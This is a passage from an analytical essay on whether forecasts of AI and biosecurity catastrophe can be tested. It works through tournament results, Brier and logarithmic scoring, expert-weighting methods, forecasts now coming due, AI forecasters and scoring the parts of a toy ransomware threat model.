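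The XPT's organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to believe, but so far it hasn't. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risks were all close to zero. This removes the simplest argument for siding with either the worried or the unworried participants. It doesn't prove that skill at short-run forecasting is useless for long-run questions, because 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and rough measurement can hide real correlations. Many of the questions also had little to do with AI catastrophe, and it is hard to see why someone who could forecast the price of hydrogen would be a better judge of whether humans can control AI.

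More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### How long would it take to test a catastrophe forecast?

The biosecurity experts who forecast epidemics for 2028 gave a risk of 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match top virologists on a test. Suppose one forecaster believes the annual risk is 0.3% and another believes it is 1.5%. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 0.997 on the first view and 0.985 on the second, so it favours the first by a ratio of only 0.997 / 0.985 = 1.012. After *n* such years, the ratio is

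(0.997 / 0.985)ⁿ

Ten quiet years give a ratio of 1.13, which should hardly change anyone's mind. Reaching a ratio of 20, a fairly modest standard of proof, takes about 247 quiet years. The risk would also have to stay the same throughout, which it can't while AI keeps changing.

A single epidemic would favour the higher estimate by a factor of 1.5 / 0.3 = 5, enough to offset the evidence from about 133 quiet years. That would still be well short of a ratio of 20, and the forecast is meant to help prevent epidemics.

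The Brier score doesn't help either. After a year without an epidemic, the first forecaster scores 0.000009 and the second 0.000225. Ordinary luck on one question about next month's inflation would affect their scores far more than this difference.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on these probabilities. They see three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

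Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident by counting past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction from AI for a forecaster to do the same. People have proposed the extinction of other animals and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that counting the harm AI has done so far doesn't solve the problem. A trend in deaths from AI would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would be based on today's technology rather than the future systems that people worry about.

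A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, and physics connects an asteroid's size to how often asteroids of that size hit and how much damage they do. AI has no comparable theory, because the uncertainty is about technical progress and what governments will do.

That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can back up only with a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor think no track record could be long enough. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score. It would take around a hundred million with the logarithmic score,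 which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened and so penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

These figures are less damning than they look, because only one event in a hundred in that mixture has a true probability below 1%, and the other 99% of the questions can't distinguish the two forecasters. Organisers could ask only about rare events. If a forecaster gives 1% to events that really have a 0.1% chance, a run of about 330 independent questions on which nothing happens would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. A tournament of that size is feasible, but telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million would take about 30,000 questions, which is much less feasible. So it is possible to find out whether someone exaggerates small risks in general, as long as the risks aren't too small. But Narayanan and Kapoor also object that someone who is good at judging the chance of a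 coup or a flood may be no good at judging the chance of an AI catastrophe, and I think that objection still holds.

They also suspect that the estimates are biased upwards. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up the subject, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so it may seem safer to aim high. The second reason is weak, because a forecaster who finds 0.01% and 10% equally believable gets the best expected score by reporting their average, about 5%. That is close to the top of the range on a logarithmic scale, but it is also the right probability to use in a cost-benefit analysis.

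### What would governments use instead?

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and different readers will interpret that word very differently. Hickman also values how probabilities change. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They gave 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same period, Foreign Policy ran a headline in December suggesting that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, and Al Jazeera ran one on 9 February ruling out an invasion.

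This argument is good for forecasting wars but weaker for forecasting extinction, because in Ukraine new evidence arrived every week and the answer came within three months. Hickman also suggests paying attention to who has been right about AI progress in the short run. That is sensible for questions about AI progress, but the XPT results do not yet support doing the same for questions about catastrophes.

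One of Hickman's invented examples happens to show why numbers are useful. Someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise their risk estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures can't all be right, because the cyberattack alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the person's present estimate, which is ten times the risk they stated. Nobody could have found the contradiction if the person had only called the risk "tiny" and the attack "worrying".

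The objection that seems most serious to me came from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which says that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. The reader asked how anyone can know which policies increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader agreed that governments should favour policies that help even if the risk is small, but thought those policies should also help if it is large. Another reader supported the essay, arguing that the case for a policy depends on how much it would change the risk, and that people who state a chance of catastrophe rarely specify which precautions they assume. For asteroids, we can ask what would happen if nobody did anything, but AI has no such baseline because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful.

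How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. If an epidemic would cost $1 trillion and a precaution would halve the chance of it, the precaution is worth $1.5 billion a year at an annual risk of 0.3%, and $7.5 billion a year at 1.5%. A government can adopt it at $1 billion a year or reject it at $10 billion without knowing which estimate is right. If the price is between $1.5 billion and $7.5 billion, the decision depends on which estimate is right, and no available test can establish that. In that range, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a probability should not settle the decision, especially if the precaution also restricts what people may do.

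### Stating how little anyone knows

A single probability can't show how much evidence an expert has. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But you can be sure of only one star in six, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. As many as four sides could have stars, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility exists because you haven't seen the other three sides, and it would disappear if you did.

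An expert's view then becomes three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration started at 25%, which could mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, in which case they know all they need to and the rest is chance. It could also mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, in which case they know almost nothing, and the little evidence they have favors no catastrophe by three to one. A government might respond to the first answer with precautions and to the second with research.

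Lohn shows that it is mathematically possible for the sceptics and the concerned group to agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and differ only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked them whether this was so, but their stated reasons suggest that they disagreed about both.

The method has its own problems, some of which Lohn admits. Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability. There are also several rules for combining experts' estimates, and they can give very different results. If one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe, another assigns 20%, and both assign the remainder to no catastrophe, their combined Plausibility is 4% under one rule and 32% under another. If both instead leave the remainder unassigned because they don't know, the combined Plausibility is 100%.

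The bigger drawback for testing is that almost no outcome could contradict someone who gives a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997. It would be a mistake to replace probabilities with these figures when a forecast can be scored, and they are more useful as labels for forecasts that can't be. Even without the mathematics, an expert who says "between 0.1% and 10%, based on two trials and a lot of guesswork" gives a government more information than one who says "1%".

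### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, developed a way to test experts that specialists in nuclear safety, volcanoes and ice sheets have used. Before the experts answer the real questions, they answer ten or more test questions from the same field, whose answers only the organisers know. For each, they give a median and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The organisers then give more weight to experts who were well calibrated and gave narrow ranges.

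The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. With 20 test questions, about one true value should fall below the range and one above it, and the other 18 should fall inside it, nine on each side of the median. The next table gives the score for three experts whose misses are split evenly between too high and too low.

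| Expert | True values outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 20 | 1 |
| B | 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| C | 10 of 20 | 0.00014 |

The organisers multiply this by a score for how narrow the ranges are, which usually varies much less between experts. A therefore gets about ten times B's weight, and C gets almost none. This weighting is harsh because overconfidence is very common, and in many panels one or two people end up with nearly all the weight.

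Abigail Colson and Cooke tested Cooke's weights on 33 studies in 2017, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the results. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and narrowness. The weighted answers scored higher because they were narrower, but their calibration was somewhat worse than that of a simple average. That may make them less suitable for estimating the risk of a catastrophe, where too narrow a range can be dangerous. Robert Clemen had objected in 2008 that weights will naturally look good on the questions used to set them, and had found a much less clear advantage on other questions. Because Cooke is an author of the most favourable evidence, a test by somebody else would be more convincing.

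The method also depends on test questions that resemble the real ones. Organisers could find plenty for the ordinary parts of an AI threat model. For example, they could ask a ransomware panel what share of an insurer's clients had working backups last year, or how a new AI system did on an unpublished hacking test. Questions about the results of uplift trials would be better still, but there are few such trials. The choice of questions affects how much weight each expert gets. In the biology laboratory trial, virologists overestimated how many novices would succeed but may have been about right on how much AI would help. Scoring them only on success rates would therefore have given their uplift forecasts too little weight.

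Test questions for AI also become outdated quickly, because an expert who understood the systems of 2024 may misjudge those of 2026. If language models play the experts, the organisers need questions whose answers have never been published, or the models may reproduce them from their training data. No test question resembles the loss of control over a superintelligent system, so the organisers can't use Cooke's method to decide whose estimate of that risk deserves the most weight.

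### Forecasts that are coming due

Some of LEAP's forecasts cover a short enough period to check. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would do this by the end of 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

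About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). A group of 10,000 AI agents had found it, and the proof had passed a check in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that by December AI had helped to solve several of the Millennium Prize problems.

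LEAP will count this as a "Yes" only if there is a credible report from the Clay Institute that somebody has found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. LEAP asked for forecasts for the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Institute's prize rules involve a two-year wait after publication, and OpenAI has said it won't seek the prize, so there may be no report by the end of 2027. Someone who gave 5% for that date would then score 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. If the Institute reported the same solution in time, that person would score 0.90.

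If the answer for 2040 is "Yes", the median expert's 60% will score 0.16, the most doubtful quarter of experts will score at least 0.49, and the most confident quarter will score less than 0.04. On Metaculus, isinlor (2020) asked the public a slightly different question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, and in November 2025 forecasters there put the chance at 38%.

Forecasters can't reliably judge how hard a question is by how hard it feels. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster said that the Millennium question had not felt harder than the others, but that only people's accuracy would show whether it was.

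LEAP's forecasts of government action have had a similar problem with definitions. In mid-2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the suspension didn't count because the models had already been released.

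Cybercrime losses are closer to what a threat model predicts. Americans reported losses of $10.3 billion to the FBI in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, LEAP's median expert predicted $25 billion if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's total will soon be known, but nobody will know which forecast to score until the end of 2030, when a panel decides whether progress was slow or rapid. If losses keep growing as they did from 2022 to 2025, they will reach about $26.6 billion in 2026, so a total near that figure would be no evidence that AI had made cybercrime worse. Only a total well above $30 billion would be surprising, and even that could be the result of one enormous theft.

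### Do AI systems forecast better than people?

If people can't build up long enough track records, AI systems might. Until recently they were clearly worse than the best human forecasters. In four quarterly comparisons that Metaculus ran between mid-2024 and mid-2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI forecasters every time, by 9 to 20 points per question. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) puts the professionals' lead on similar questions from May to August 2026 at 0.26 points, a statistical tie. AI systems have also improved in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. One AI forecaster came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring of 2026, and in September AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the contest before.

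Metaculus bases these points on the logarithmic score. A lead of 20 points roughly means that, on a typical question, the professionals gave about 22% more probability to the actual outcome. A lead of 0.26 points means about 0.3% more.

For AI risk, the main advantage of using a language model as a forecaster is that it can answer thousands of questions. The 330 questions about rare events needed to expose a forecaster who exaggerates are a lot to ask of a cybersecurity specialist, but a program could answer them in an afternoon. The questions would have to be about the future, because a model tested on past events may have read about the outcomes, and telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work well.

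The other obstacle, for AI forecasters as for people, is that a good record on elections, prices and wars shows only that a forecaster handles such questions well. The XPT found no link between that kind of record and any particular view of catastrophe, and nobody has shown that there is one for AI forecasters. AI systems also change every few months, so the one with the good record may not make the next forecast.

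### Which parts of a threat model can be scored?

Since there are no past AI catastrophes to check a whole model against, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of it. For instance, researchers can compare the result of an uplift trial with the model's prediction before using that result to improve the model. Once the model includes the result, agreement between the two is not evidence that the model predicts well.

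The toy ransomware model has parts of both kinds.

| Part of the model | What could score it |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Counts of attacks on decoy computers |
| Chance of each step, for ordinary criminals | Trials with people of similar skill, and records of break-ins |
| Damage per attack | Insurance claims |
| Chance of each step, for a top state team | Very little, since nobody can run a realistic trial |
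| Whether the list of steps is complete | No score, though an attack by another route would expose a gap |
| Chance of a catastrophe on a scale never seen | Nothing within a useful time |

The parts near the top of the model are easy to test. The model predicts that gangs using AI will make 90 attempts a year with a 12% chance of success each, or about 11 successes. Without AI, the chance was 5%. Suppose that in the first year the gangs use AI, they make 90 attempts and succeed three times. This result is about 56 times as likely if the chance is still 5% as if it has risen to 12%. One year of good records would then be strong evidence against the model's claim about success rates, while 247 years would barely be enough to settle the argument about epidemics. The number of attempts would match the prediction, so a defender would also have reason to keep that part of the model.

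Estimates for later steps are harder to test than those for early ones, because fewer attacks get that far. Out of 1,000 attempts in the toy model, 600 would get into the network and 300 would gain administrator rights, leaving 300 in which to observe whether gangs manage to lock the files. In a chain of three steps that each succeed one time in ten, only ten of 1,000 attempts would reach the last step. This matters for threat models of catastrophe because the final steps, which have the fewest observations, usually determine how bad the outcome is.

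When estimates can't be scored against outcomes, Jackson and colleagues suggest weaker checks. Modellers can vary each input to see how much the result changes, and check whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers. A model that fails these checks cannot support a precise estimate, though the workshop's participants recognised that a model can pass both and still be wrong about the world.

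The workshop also favoured listing each model's assumptions, with the evidence for each, and reviewing the model when an assumption fails rather than once a year. A team could add a short-run prediction to every assumption that allows one. For the toy model, the team might write that it will lower its estimate of what AI adds if fewer than six of the next 90 attempts succeed. It would have to write this down before the year begins, because afterwards it could always find a reason why three successes fit the model.
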